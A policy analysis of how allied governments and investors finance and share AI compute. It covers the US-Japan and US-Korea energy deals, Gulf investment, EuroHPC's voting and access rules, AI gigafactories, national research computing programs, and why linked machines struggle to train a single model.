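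| SoftBank's SB Energy, with the utility AEP Ohio | Power lines and substations for the Ohio campus | $4.2 billion | Some major equipment secured |

The Ohio plant would be the largest gas plant ever built in the United States. E&E News' *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects* puts Japan's backing for its first three big energy projects at more than $100 billion. Progress varies. NextEra Energy (2026) has signed final agreements with both governments, while analysts interviewed by Gearino (2026), in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*, saw more problems than potential benefits in the Ohio plan. Official lists of projects that interest companies include much larger sums. For example, Japan's Ministry of Finance's *Joint Fact Sheet for Japan-U.S. Investment* (2025) lists up to $100 billion for Westinghouse reactors, but as a statement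 of interest, not an approved investment.

If completed, the three gas projects would supply nearly 26 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, although most of these plants will open later. The allies are paying for a part of AI infrastructure that is in short supply but makes up a small share of the total cost. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for Abu Dhabi, data centers using all the power from the Texas plant would cost about $245 billion to build and equip, eleven times as much as the plant.

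The Texas project is the best test of the Korean terms. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026), in *Korea and the United States Announce Historic Strategic Investment Projects*, describes the plant as dedicated to data centers on the same site. Two American companies, NextEra and the developer Related, will operate it, according to the department's *Fact Sheet* (2026). South Korea will provide all the money. The first turbines should start in 2029 and the full plant in 2032. Data center operators will pay a fixed charge for capacity and cover fuel costs, according to Lee's *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects* (2026), but the contract is not expected to be final until 2027.

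*Korea's first US investment hinges on long-term power buyers* (Nam, 2026) reports a government estimate that the project could generate up to $45.4 billion over 20 years. South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, explained the cash flow as 6.5 gigawatts times $70 or $80. If he meant dollars per megawatt-hour, the plant would take in about $4.5 billion a year at the higher price and full capacity. Half of that over 20 years is about $45 billion, so the official estimate may be South Korea's half of the maximum revenue. Annual revenue would be a fifth of the plant's cost, which is about what the hypothetical plant above would need to repay its investor on schedule, with very little room for running costs, repairs or a lower price.

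South Korea is also paying well before the plant has customers. The United States has asked for a second installment of $7.6 billion by December 22, 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Korea to decide by Dec. 22 on $7.6 bil. US funding request*). If South Korea agrees, it will have paid $10 billion, about 45 percent of the cost, before construction begins. It may also spend up to $10 billion this year on equipment for the reactors. Together those payments would use up the annual cap.

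### Loans, equity and guarantees

The headline totals combine different kinds of finance. An equity investor owns part of a business and shares its profits and losses. A lender is owed a fixed return. A guarantor pays only if a borrower fails to, so a $5 billion guarantee may never cost the guarantor anything. Japan's chief negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, said in July 2025 that equity might make up only 1 or 2 percent of the $550 billion, with the rest in loans and guarantees.

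Japan is using all three for the New York chip plant, through state-linked financial institutions, according to Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026). State lenders can lend directly, and a public insurer can guarantee commercial bank loans. The project still has to receive the money in cash, so the guarantee affects who in Japan bears a loss without reducing what the American side receives.

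South Korea created a state investment corporation for its US investments. The corporation can draw on returns from the country's foreign exchange reserves and issue government-guaranteed bonds, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026). The institute is a Washington think tank registered as an agent of a South Korean public body. Korean and Japanese investors have a weak position in the projects, whatever their governments call the financing. Their return is limited like a lender's, but they get paid only if the project earns enough, and the United States wholly owns each Korean project company.

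### What the Supreme Court changed

In early 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorize them. The ruling removed much of the threat that had led the allies to negotiate. In principle, Japan and South Korea could have questioned why they should keep paying for relief from tariffs the president had no power to impose.

Neither country pulled out. The ruling left in place tariffs on particular industries under Section 232, a national security provision, including those on cars, a leading export of both. The administration also began to replace the lost tariffs under other laws. After the ruling, South Korea's parliament passed the law it needed to fund the investments, and the country made its first payment in October. Its finance ministry acknowledged in December that refusing to make the second could bring new tariffs.

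The ruling may have made the bargain less certain for the allies without making it cheaper. Their tariff rates now depend more on laws that let Washington change rates industry by industry. The Korea Economic Institute warns that the memorandum may not stop the United States from using tariffs to press for other concessions, such as more money for defense.

### Gulf funds and SoftBank

Gulf states invest mainly through sovereign wealth funds and companies close to their rulers. The UAE has gone furthest. In the agreement behind its Abu Dhabi campus, it promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Matching the whole 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $190 billion if every gigawatt cost what Epoch AI estimates for the first. But "invest in" is loose wording, so a minority stake in a large site might count toward the total.

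MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed technology investor, was one of the first shareholders in Stargate. In October 2025, MGX, BlackRock, Nvidia, Microsoft and others agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about $40 billion. These are ordinary equity stakes, which can bring profits and board seats and may later be sold. The Saudi company DataVolt announced plans in May 2025 to invest $20 billion in American data centers and energy.

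The UAE's reward was access to advanced chips. Japan and South Korea could already buy those, so they bargained for lower tariffs.

SoftBank is a private company investing for profit. In January 2025 it helped launch Stargate, a venture that planned to invest $500 billion over four years, and took responsibility for the venture's finances. It is also a major shareholder in OpenAI, Stargate's main customer. According to WHK Radio's *Japan to invest $36B in U.S. energy, mineral projects*, SoftBank has bought a former electric vehicle factory in Ohio to support Stargate.

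SoftBank plans to build data centers at Portsmouth, on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant, with support from Japanese public money. Under the arrangement described in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026), Japan funds most of the power supply, and a company linked to SB Energy leases the federal land for the data centers. The $33.3 billion covers only the gas generation, so SoftBank and its partners would have to raise the money for the data centers, roughly $380 billion at the Abu Dhabi price.

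### What the investors get

Neither memorandum gives the investing country any computing time or a say over which companies rent the data centers, what models they train or who can use those models. Japan and South Korea can comment on projects before the president chooses them and can propose suppliers. After that, their main right is to a share of the cash. SoftBank and MGX are better placed because they own parts of businesses, but equity alone doesn't give them computing time either.

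The United States defends these terms by arguing that it contributes much more than permission to build. It offers sites, faster permits, a vast market and help finding customers. Lutnick has argued that Japan earns its return while America gains strategic assets. He has also said the projects have "virtually no risk", which is hard to reconcile with a $22.3 billion power plant that had no confirmed customers when South Korea chose to fund it.

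The strongest argument for the allies is that they avoid higher tariffs. South Korea exported about $128 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so ten extra points of tariff on all of them would come to about $13 billion a year. That is less than the $20 billion cap, but South Korea should get its investment back if the projects succeed, whereas tariffs would not be refunded. Allied companies also win business. Tokyo Electron is expected to supply equipment for the New York chip plant, and Renesas plans to buy the plant's products. South Korea hopes to sell its own reactor design in the United States and may gain a stake of 5 to 10 percent in Westinghouse.

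Allies object mainly to the risk. The Korea Economic Institute argues that Washington has a reason to pick risky projects with high potential returns, because South Korea supplies the money and the United States keeps most of the profit. The commercial test should limit this, but the US committee applies it.

Computing time would be a small addition to the next round of deals. One percent of the Texas plant's output is about 65 megawatts, more than the first 41 megawatts that Amazon and SK plan to open at Ulsan in 2027. South Korea would still have to buy or rent the chips. It has some leverage to ask for computing time because the power contracts for the Texas site are still under negotiation and it still has more than half of the plant's cost to pay.

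## EuroHPC: how European states buy and share supercomputers

European governments already buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU, or EuroHPC), and the states that pay for a machine get a share of its computing time. A joint undertaking is an EU legal body through which the Union, states and companies fund and run a shared program. Supercomputers are clusters that scientists have long used for work such as climate modeling and drug design, and the newest ones contain AI chips.

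EuroHPC was founded in 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. Its current legal basis, *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, runs until the end of 2033. EuroHPC can own machines, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A state can leave on six months' notice but remains bound by earlier commitments. Members' rights and duties are therefore firmer than Japan's under its memorandum with the United States.

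### Members, votes and money

The members are the EU (represented by the European Commission), the participating states and a few industry associations. Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, counted 36 states and three associations. Switzerland has since become the 38th state, according to EuroHPC JU. Norway, Turkey and Britain also take part from outside the EU. Data Center Dynamics' *UK joins European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* describes Britain's entry as part of its return to EU research programs after Brexit.

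The Commission has one representative on the Governing Board, as does each state. The industry associations may attend but have no vote. The Commission casts half of all votes as a single block, so nothing passes without it, but it can't decide anything alone. How the states divide the other half depends on what is being decided. The table gives the 2021 rules for supercomputers.

| Decision | How the states' half is divided | Needed to pass |
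|---|---|---|
| General rules, including who may use the Union's hours | Equally among all participating states | The Commission and half of the states' votes |
| Which machines to buy and which sites will host them | Among EU member states only | The Commission and 55 percent of those states, with 65 percent of their population |
| The tender, the supplier and the later disposal of one machine | In proportion to what each state contributes to that machine | 75 percent of all votes |

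In decisions about a single machine, the Commission holds 50 of the 100 votes, and the states paying for it share the other 50 in proportion to their contributions. A state that covers a fifth of the states' share of the funding has 10 votes. The Commission needs 25 votes from the states, so a state that covers more than half of their share, and therefore has over 25 votes, can block the choice of supplier on its own.

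The 2021 law allowed up to €3.08 billion from the EU budget for 2021 to 2027, provided the states together at least matched it. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) raised the ceiling to €4.12 billion. Twice that is about €8.2 billion, the total EuroHPC budget given in TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026). The associations must add at least €900 million, and can count research costs that their members bear themselves as in-kind contributions, meaning staff, equipment or services provided instead of cash. If the states or the associations don't contribute, the Commission can reduce or suspend the EU's funding.

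EuroHPC's seven-year budget of €8.2 billion (about $9.4 billion) also has to cover quantum computers, fast networks, training and research grants. By comparison, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE will cost an estimated $7.6 billion.

### How EuroHPC chooses a site

EuroHPC first publishes a call for sites. Computing centers, which the law calls hosting entities, apply with the backing of their own government or of a hosting consortium, a group of states that have agreed to share the cost. The board compares the total cost of buying and running the machine at each site, the center's experience, the quality of its building and network connections, and the service it can offer users. Each applicant also needs a written commitment from its backers to pay everything the Union doesn't.

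The machine must be in an EU member state. A country that wins one of the larger machines can't compete for another of the same kind for five years. This gives more countries a turn, but it also stops EuroHPC from creating one very large site by expanding it every year or two.

EuroHPC uses Union money to pay up to half of the purchase and running costs of its most powerful class of machine, which it owns outright. For mid-range machines the limit is 35 percent, and EuroHPC owns them jointly with the states. A 2024 amendment set the limit for AI supercomputers at half of the purchase price, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council validates position on use of supercomputers for development of AI*.

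The winning center signs a hosting agreement before EuroHPC invites suppliers to bid. The agreement sets the Union's access to the machine, the states' share of the cost, how the center will count hours, and what will happen to the machine at the end. EU law governs the agreement, and disputes go to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

### LUMI-AI: who pays and who gets the hours

LUMI-AI will be in Kajaani, in northern Finland, and will have about ten times the AI capacity of LUMI, an existing EuroHPC supercomputer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, put the price at €387.8 million (about $449 million). EuroHPC pays half, and Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pay the rest.

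Norway, a EuroHPC member outside the EU, has no vote under the 2021 rules on where such a machine goes, but as a contributor it votes on who builds it. The builder is Bull, which the French state bought in March 2026, though France is not one of the six paying states. EuroHPC chooses suppliers by tender and, unlike the European Space Agency, doesn't promise paying states contracts for their own companies.

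The Union's share of the hours follows its share of the cost, so an even split should give it half of the machine's time. The six states get the other half and may divide it however they like. If they divide it by payment, each state's portion of that half equals its share of the six states' combined contribution.

Converting this into GPU-hours requires estimating LUMI-AI's size. Stargate UAE's first phase will cost about $30,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, LUMI-AI would match about 15,000 H100s and provide 131 million GPU-hours a year if it ran continuously. The estimate is rough because LUMI-AI's price also covers ordinary processors, while Stargate UAE's includes buildings. The national shares in the table are examples.

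| Contributor | Pays | Share of the machine | GPU-hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with 5 percent of the six states' half | €9.7 million | 2.5 percent | 3.3 million |
| State with 20 percent | €38.8 million | 10 percent | 13 million |
| State with 50 percent | €97 million | 25 percent | 33 million |
| The Union | €193.9 million | 50 percent | 66 million |

Thirteen million GPU-hours is enough for a country's researchers to train many small models, or to adapt large ones that others have published. But training Grok 4 took about 140 million GPU-hours at full speed. All of LUMI-AI would need about 13 months to do the same work, and a state with a tenth of the machine would need more than ten years.

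LUMI-AI should arrive in the second half of 2027. The host center must then run it, give all contributors their computing time and send EuroHPC an audited account of the hours every January. If the rules for EuroHPC's most powerful class apply to LUMI-AI, EuroHPC will own it for at least five years after it passes its acceptance test. EuroHPC can then sell it, scrap it or transfer it to the host center, which would pay its remaining value.

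### Who can use the machines

Each state decides who gets its own hours. The Governing Board sets the rules for the Union's half, which is open to users in any EU country. It is also open to users in countries associated with Horizon Europe, which funds research, or Digital Europe, which funds the spread of new technology. Users elsewhere need a special decision by the board.

Researchers apply through calls that stay open all year, with regular cut-off dates. Other experts in the field judge the proposals, and the board approves the winners. In November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU, the board approved the eighth round of its Extreme Scale calls, which are for the largest projects. Access is free for public bodies, small companies working on their own innovations, and larger companies whose research has EU funding. Most users must publish what they learn, but those small companies don't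 have to.

A company that wants time for ordinary commercial work pays the market price. Such work can take up no more than 20 percent of the Union's hours, which on LUMI-AI would be a tenth of the machine's total hours. A company could hardly run a popular AI service within that limit, and under the law, these machines are meant mainly for research.

The board can set aside computing time for projects of strategic importance without the usual competition. The Commission can ask for immediate access in an emergency, or for the Union's security and defense, although the machines are otherwise for civilian use. A European frontier model could probably qualify as strategic, but the board would have to take time away from many smaller projects.

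### What Canada gains by joining

In October 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen confirmed that Canada would join EuroHPC. According to TechSpot, she said that Canadian companies would get privileged access to Europe's supercomputers and that start-ups and research organizations could also take part. Canada would be the 39th participating state and the first from outside Europe and its neighborhood.

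A non-EU country can apply if it is associated with Horizon Europe or Digital Europe. Canada has been associated with Horizon Europe since 2024 (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). On a plain reading of the 2021 law, Canadian users can therefore already apply for the Union's hours on any machine EuroHPC has bought since 2020. If so, Canadians already had a formal right to some of the access that von der Leyen described.

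Membership adds a seat on the board and an equal vote with other states on general rules, including the conditions for access. Canada can't host a EuroHPC machine or vote on which European site gets one, but it can join a hosting consortium, as Norway did. A host center may invite new states after it has won a machine, if the Commission agrees. The newcomer's hours then come out of the states' share, not the Union's.

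TechSpot's report gives no figure for what Canada will pay. The law requires new members to contribute but sets no fee, so each state decides how much to offer. A modest contribution would give Canada a vote and the chance to compete for computing time. Canada would have to help pay for a particular machine to get guaranteed hours. Five percent of the states' half of a machine like LUMI-AI would cost it about €10 million.

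Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment considers cooperation between middle powers (wealthy, technically capable states other than the United States and China) an obvious first step. But he expects it to have little practical effect on American dominance unless the partners also build on a massive scale. The terms of membership support that view, because Canada's entry gives it rights to existing European machines but does not by itself pay for a new one.

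### From AI factories to gigafactories

EuroHPC's early machines were for science. The 2024 amendment added AI factories, which are supercomputing centers with AI-ready machines and specialists who help users train models. EuroHPC JU (2024) listed start-ups, industry, universities and public bodies among their intended users. Europe now has 19 AI factories.

Buying their machines takes time. The contract for LUMI-AI was only the sixth under the program, and it came more than two years after the amendment took effect. In November 2026 the board approved the launch of a tender for another AI supercomputer, PIAST, so suppliers had not yet bid for it.

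The Council concluded in January 2026 that even the most advanced AI factories would mainly produce mid-range models. It expected the next frontier models to need at least three to four times as many chips. The Union's answer is the AI gigafactory, a site with about 100,000 advanced chips that could train very large models and run them for many users.

Gigafactories reverse the balance between public and private money. A group of companies builds and runs the site and pays most of the cost. The EU can contribute at most 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the states involved must at least match the EU's contribution. An EU-controlled company headquartered in the EU must represent the group. A committee of the Commission and the paying states must approve any change of control and any deal giving foreign organizations access that could threaten the EU's security.

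EuroHPC opened its call for AI gigafactories on July 30, 2026. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports that the call covers up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the Union originally planned up to five sites and raised the number after a strong response to an earlier round.

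Most of the public money is not yet certain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget and plans another €4 billion from the next budget, which governments have yet to adopt. The states would match both sums. About €2 billion of the planned €30 billion is therefore firm.

Governments also start paying only when the machines are running. The law let the Union either help pay for the equipment or promise to buy computing time, and the tender uses the second method, so the companies must first raise the full cost. This protects taxpayers if a site never opens, but the companies bear the construction risk and still have to find customers for most of the capacity.

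The most likely large customers are American companies. Open Future, a European digital policy group, found that the tender allows hyperscalers to be anchor customers, and that its sovereignty conditions may not cover the services they run on a site. Bidders that depend on a few big customers must show how they will attract more European customers over time. A gigafactory could still spend its first years renting much of its capacity to Microsoft or Google. The main differences from the data centers those companies already rent in Europe would be its European operator and the computing hours that governments had reserved.

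If the Union's reserved share were 17 percent of the time on 100,000 chips, it would have about 149 million GPU-hours a year, slightly more than Grok 4 needed. The 2026 law allows EuroHPC to give such time free to European projects that develop open frontier models, chosen through a Union-wide competition. The winners would have to make their models widely available to European governments, scientists and companies.

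### Delays and missing bids

Von der Leyen announced the plan for AI gigafactories in February 2025. An informal call then drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to the European Commission. The amended law followed in January 2026, and the formal call opened six months later. Bids were originally due on November 12, but on October 22 Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received none and had moved the deadline to December 3.

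Large consortia tend to submit at the last moment, so having no submissions three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence of failure. The extension does suggest that the consortia needed more time. The 77 early proposals are not much better evidence of demand, because they were expressions of interest that didn't commit anyone to spending money.

Portugal intended to bid for a gigafactory at Sines, offering to buy up to €200 million of computing time with public money, and EuroHPC would match that amount. The tender expects a gigafactory to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so the two purchases would cover at most a tenth of the cost. The head of the Portuguese-German chamber of commerce said that German investors were interested but worried about bureaucracy, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

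Under the original timetable, EuroHPC would choose the winners by early 2027 and construction would start that year. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives a target opening date of mid-2028. Even without further delay, that would be about 40 months after the announcement. If the compute used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs will grow about two hundredfold in those 40 months.

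### EuroHPC as a template for frontier compute

EuroHPC's great strength is that contributors know what they will get before they pay. A small state can spend €10 million on part of a machine it could not afford alone, and the host country has no right to keep the computing time for itself. Countries outside the EU can also take part, as Norway does in LUMI-AI.

The same rules make it hard to train a frontier model, because they divide a machine's time among many contributors and then among many projects. The board could make an exception, but researchers in the states that paid for the machine would then have to wait.

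Hardware also ages faster than EuroHPC replaces it. EuroHPC keeps its most powerful machines for at least five years, about a year longer than a leading chip typically stays in use for frontier training. A host can upgrade a machine only once, for no more than 30 percent of the original price. A six-year-old supercomputer is still very useful for climate research, but frontier developers would probably have moved on to newer hardware.

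Dividing the money among sites is a bigger obstacle than the total amount. At the Abu Dhabi price per megawatt, €30 billion would buy about 900 megawatts of AI data centers, close to the size of OpenAI's site in Texas. Split evenly among seven gigafactories, it would give each about €4.3 billion, enough for about 130 megawatts, or some 64,000 chips like those going to Abu Dhabi. A site with 100,000 chips would need cheaper chips or more money.

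Spreading the sites makes sense because few places in Europe could supply 900 megawatts to one customer soon, and governments are more willing to pay for a machine in their own country. The 2026 law allows several sites to operate as one gigafactory with fast links between them, though training would still be easier at a single site.

European suppliers provide some of the equipment. LUMI-AI has a warm-water cooling system, a Bull network connecting its processors, and a data center network from the Finnish company Nokia. Its AI chips come from the American company AMD. The EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places Germany's JUPITER among the world's ten most powerful systems. JUPITER's chips come from Nvidia, another American company. In *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, Stan (2026) expects the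 gigafactories to rely on American chips too.

EuroHPC can exclude suppliers on security grounds, but excluding American chipmakers would leave it without the chips it needs for frontier training. The Commission hopes steady demand from gigafactories will encourage companies to design AI chips in Europe and, later, to make them there. In the meantime, EuroHPC may negotiate bulk contracts for chips on behalf of all the sites. That could get them a better price or earlier delivery, but the chips would still be subject to US export controls.

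## National research computing programmes and plans to link them

Outside EuroHPC, allied governments mostly buy their own research computers and allocate time on them to their own researchers. If they gave each other's scientists access, they would have a looser pool, in which each country keeps its computers and trades computing time with the others.

### The programs in late 2026

One of the United States' two programs, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), matches researchers with computing time contributed by federal agencies, universities and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, launched it as a pilot in January 2024 and counts over 800 projects and more than 25 private partners so far. In September 2026, NSF created a permanent operations center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run for $35 million over five years, according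 to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The money pays for a portal, training and user support, while contributors still supply the chips.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the supercomputers and data of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories and to double American scientific productivity within a decade. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) put partner support at just over $800 million in July 2026. After the mission's first year, the department reported that it had 297 research projects and that partners had promised AI tools and computing worth $2.5 billion.

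| Program | Main chips | Budget | Operator | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: NAIRR | Contributed time on many machines | $35 million over five years for the operations center | San Diego Supercomputer Center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center | Researchers and teachers working through US organizations |
| United States: Genesis Mission | Lux: over 4,000 AMD chips; about 110,000 Nvidia chips planned at Argonne | $5 billion in federal commitments, plus partner support | National laboratories | Selected projects and Japanese partner teams; half of Lux is for paying users |
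| United Kingdom: AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI: 5,448 Nvidia GH200s; Dawn: 1,024 Intel chips | £225 million for Isambard-AI; over £1 billion planned for expansion by 2030 | Universities of Bristol and Cambridge | UK-based researchers, public bodies and small companies |
| Canada: Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | Modest clusters for three AI institutes; a large public machine planned | C$2 billion, announced in 2024 | Universities and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada | Researchers at Canadian institutions; smaller Canadian companies can get help buying time |
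| Japan: Fugaku and ABCI 3.0 | Fugaku: 158,976 CPUs and no GPUs; ABCI: 6,128 Nvidia H200s | About ¥130 billion for Fugaku | The research institutes RIKEN and AIST | Researchers and companies, through national calls or for a fee |
| South Korea: Hangang | 8,496 Nvidia GH200s | About ₩380 billion | KISTI, the national science computing institute | Korean universities, institutes and companies |

The White House's $5 billion figure, reported in Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026), covers research as well as machines. Hangang was due to enter service in the second half of 2026, according to KISTI (2026).

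Canada's sovereign computing plan sets aside up to C$1 billion for public machines, C$700 million to attract private data centers and C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing. The first private award, of up to C$240 million, went to the Canadian developer Cohere, which chose the American company CoreWeave to run the data center. The plan can therefore fund computing hosted by a foreign company.

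Britain may get a large addition to its research computing from Nvidia, which in October 2026 promised $250 million of computing time over five years for research on the safety of AI agents. Nvidia has yet to choose the providers or agree on terms (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*). At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the pledge would provide 20 million GPU-hours a year, about two-fifths of Isambard-AI's annual capacity.

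Only Genesis has plans for a machine big enough to train a frontier model. Genesis projects get half of the time on Lux, about 14 million GPU-hours a year, according to figures from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility in Tennessee, which houses the machine. Each of Lux's chips is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, but the whole machine would still need about two years to repeat the training of Grok 4. Power Magazine (2026) reports plans for a 100,000-chip cluster at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois in 2027, which could repeat that training in about a month at full speed. Nvidia and Oracle are building that cluster and a smaller one with about 10,000 chips. Both were still at an early stage when the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility described them in *Genesis Mission*.

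### How an exchange of hours would work

Researchers based outside the United States are usually ineligible for American computing time. The NAIRR Pilot requires all users to work through an organization physically based in the United States, so an American at Oxford can't apply. Most of its machines don't require citizenship, so a British scientist at the University of Texas can apply to use them. Individual machines may have further rules, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*.

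If Britain and the United States agreed to swap time on Isambard-AI and Lux, they would have to decide whose review of a project counts. If Oak Ridge accepted a British panel's decision, researchers would need to apply only once, but Oak Ridge would lose some control over what runs on its machine. The two governments said in their 2025 memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, that they intended to allocate compute for joint research through the existing processes of NAIRR and the British AI Research Resource. The United States suspended work on the memorandum that December.

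The two centers would also need an exchange rate for GPU-hours. Going by peak speed alone, 5 million GPU-hours in Bristol would be worth about 2 million at Oak Ridge. Lux's chips also have three times as much memory, which helps with large models, but a team that has written its software for Nvidia chips would have to adapt it for AMD's. Britain and South Korea could trade more easily because Isambard-AI and Hangang use the same Nvidia chip.

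Checking users' identities would be fairly simple, because researchers can already log in to many foreign services with their university accounts through a network called eduGAIN. The login confirms where they work, but American national laboratories also vet foreign users before letting them in. US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, so a laboratory that runs controlled software has to keep some foreign users away from it.

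The data must also reach the machine. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes 22 hours to cross a link that carries 100 gigabits per second, and nine days at 10 gigabits per second. Some data, such as hospital records, may not be allowed to leave the country.

Swapping computing hours between countries does not add to total computing power, but it helps when a foreign machine suits a project better than the one at home, or when one center has spare time while another has a queue.

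### Why linked machines do not form one training cluster

An exchange lets a team move its work to another country's machine. Using both countries' machines for a single training run is much harder because the chips have to communicate constantly.

Developers usually split a large model across many chips. If a model has 100 layers and its chips must swap results four times per layer, each training step requires 400 swaps. If a swap inside a cluster takes ten microseconds, all 400 take 4 milliseconds. Between Texas and Tokyo, where a signal needs about 50 milliseconds each way, they would take about 20 seconds. More bandwidth would not shorten the delay, because the signal already travels at about the speed of light in glass.

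The developers could instead give each site a complete copy of the model and a different part of the data. The sites would only need to combine their changes to the weights after each step. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, that means sending 200 gigabytes, which would take 16 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If the calculations in each step took ten seconds, the chips would spend more than half their time waiting. Inside Lux, every chip has its own 400-gigabit-per-second connection, so its 4,000 chips together have 16,000 times the bandwidth of that link.

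Sites can spend less time waiting if they combine their changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains alone for many steps before the sites average their results. Averaging once every 100 steps would add 16 seconds to nearly 17 minutes of work. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between averages, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing, especially with many sites. Each site also needs enough chips to hold the whole model.

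Small developers have used such methods to train increasingly large models over the internet. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. Its 2025 model, INTELLECT-2, has 32 billion weights, but the scattered machines only improved an existing model through trial and error, which requires less communication. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, has 72 billion weights, and its developers trained it from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Its training took about half a trillion trillion operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, which is a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

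Large companies can do more to link their data centers because they can afford dedicated fiber. Microsoft, for example, has linked AI data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia to use both for the same training runs. National research centers mostly share academic networks with many other users.

Federated learning uses the same kind of averaging to protect data. Each site trains on its own records and sends out only changes to the model, so hospitals in two countries could build a model together without exchanging patient files. The changes can still reveal information about the records, and extra protection can slow training or make the model less accurate. In 2025 researchers from the University of Cambridge and the start-up Flower Labs presented a federated system that had trained models with up to 7 billion weights.

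*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that countries could reach frontier scale by coordinating their existing and planned machines. The existing machines alone would fall well short. Isambard-AI, Hangang, ABCI 3.0 and Germany's JUPITER have about 44,000 chips between them, all roughly as fast as an H100. Running together at peak speed, they would need more than four months to match the computing used to train Grok 4. At 40 percent of peak speed, which is typical of large training runs, they would need about eleven months, before counting any delay from the links between them.

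### The links that exist

GENCI, the French national supercomputing agency, is working with the University of Bristol on distributed and federated training. According to the OECD piece, their approach would let centers contribute to a shared training run while keeping control of their data and machines. If the approach works well, allies could train useful scientific models on data they can't send abroad, even if the models are far from the frontier.

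The Trillion Parameter Consortium brings together supercomputing centers and laboratories from around the world, including the United States, to work on very large models for science and engineering. It has no cluster of its own, so members still depend on individual centers for computing time.

The most substantial link is between the United States and Japan, which became the first foreign partner in Genesis in June 2026. Each country plans to contribute $500 million over five years if its legislature provides the money, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). Eleven joint teams will have access to the department's supercomputers and Fugaku for work on subjects such as fusion, quantum computing and new materials.

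The agreement addresses the eligibility problem by allowing researchers from each country to get the same permissions and approvals as the other's own researchers, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026). When they signed, the two sides were still discussing how to handle and share important data. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, said each country's contribution reflected its computing, data, facilities and expertise, so the $1 billion partly reflects the value of things they already have.

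R&D World describes planned cooperation between Genesis and K-Moonshot, a South Korean programme of 12 research missions over ten years. The cooperation would build on an agreement that the leaders of the United States, Japan and South Korea reached at Camp David in 2023.

### Genesis and the AUKUS proposal

Three months before the Japanese deal, the AI governance researcher Javaid Iqbal Sofi argued in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (2026) that Washington was locking its allies out of Genesis. Sofi points out that the order creating Genesis details how American companies can take part but gives foreign partners a single vague sentence. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and according to Sofi all of them were American.

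Sofi is mainly concerned about AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Pillar II of the pact covers advanced technology such as quantum computing and autonomous vehicles. Sofi argues that the AI for such systems needs computing power on the scale of the Energy Department's supercomputers. Without access to those machines, Australia and Britain would have to build their own, which is slow and expensive, or negotiate secure cloud services one program at a time.

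The proposed solution would extend the department's Cooperative Research and Development Agreements to the AUKUS governments. National laboratories already use these contracts to work with companies and settle in advance who will own the results. Work on agreed defense priorities would be pre-approved, officials would review other projects individually, and Congress would be told about very large allocations. An Australian model trained on secret submarine data would remain under Australian control, with technical safeguards to prevent the United States from using it without Australia.

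That last promise would be hard to enforce on an American machine. Sofi acknowledges that Australians may doubt whether their data would stay theirs, and that the United States and Australia don't recognize each other's security clearances, so researchers must be vetted twice. Lux isn't ready for much of this work either. Oak Ridge plans to add the controls needed for data covered by US arms export rules, but hadn't done so when it described the machine.

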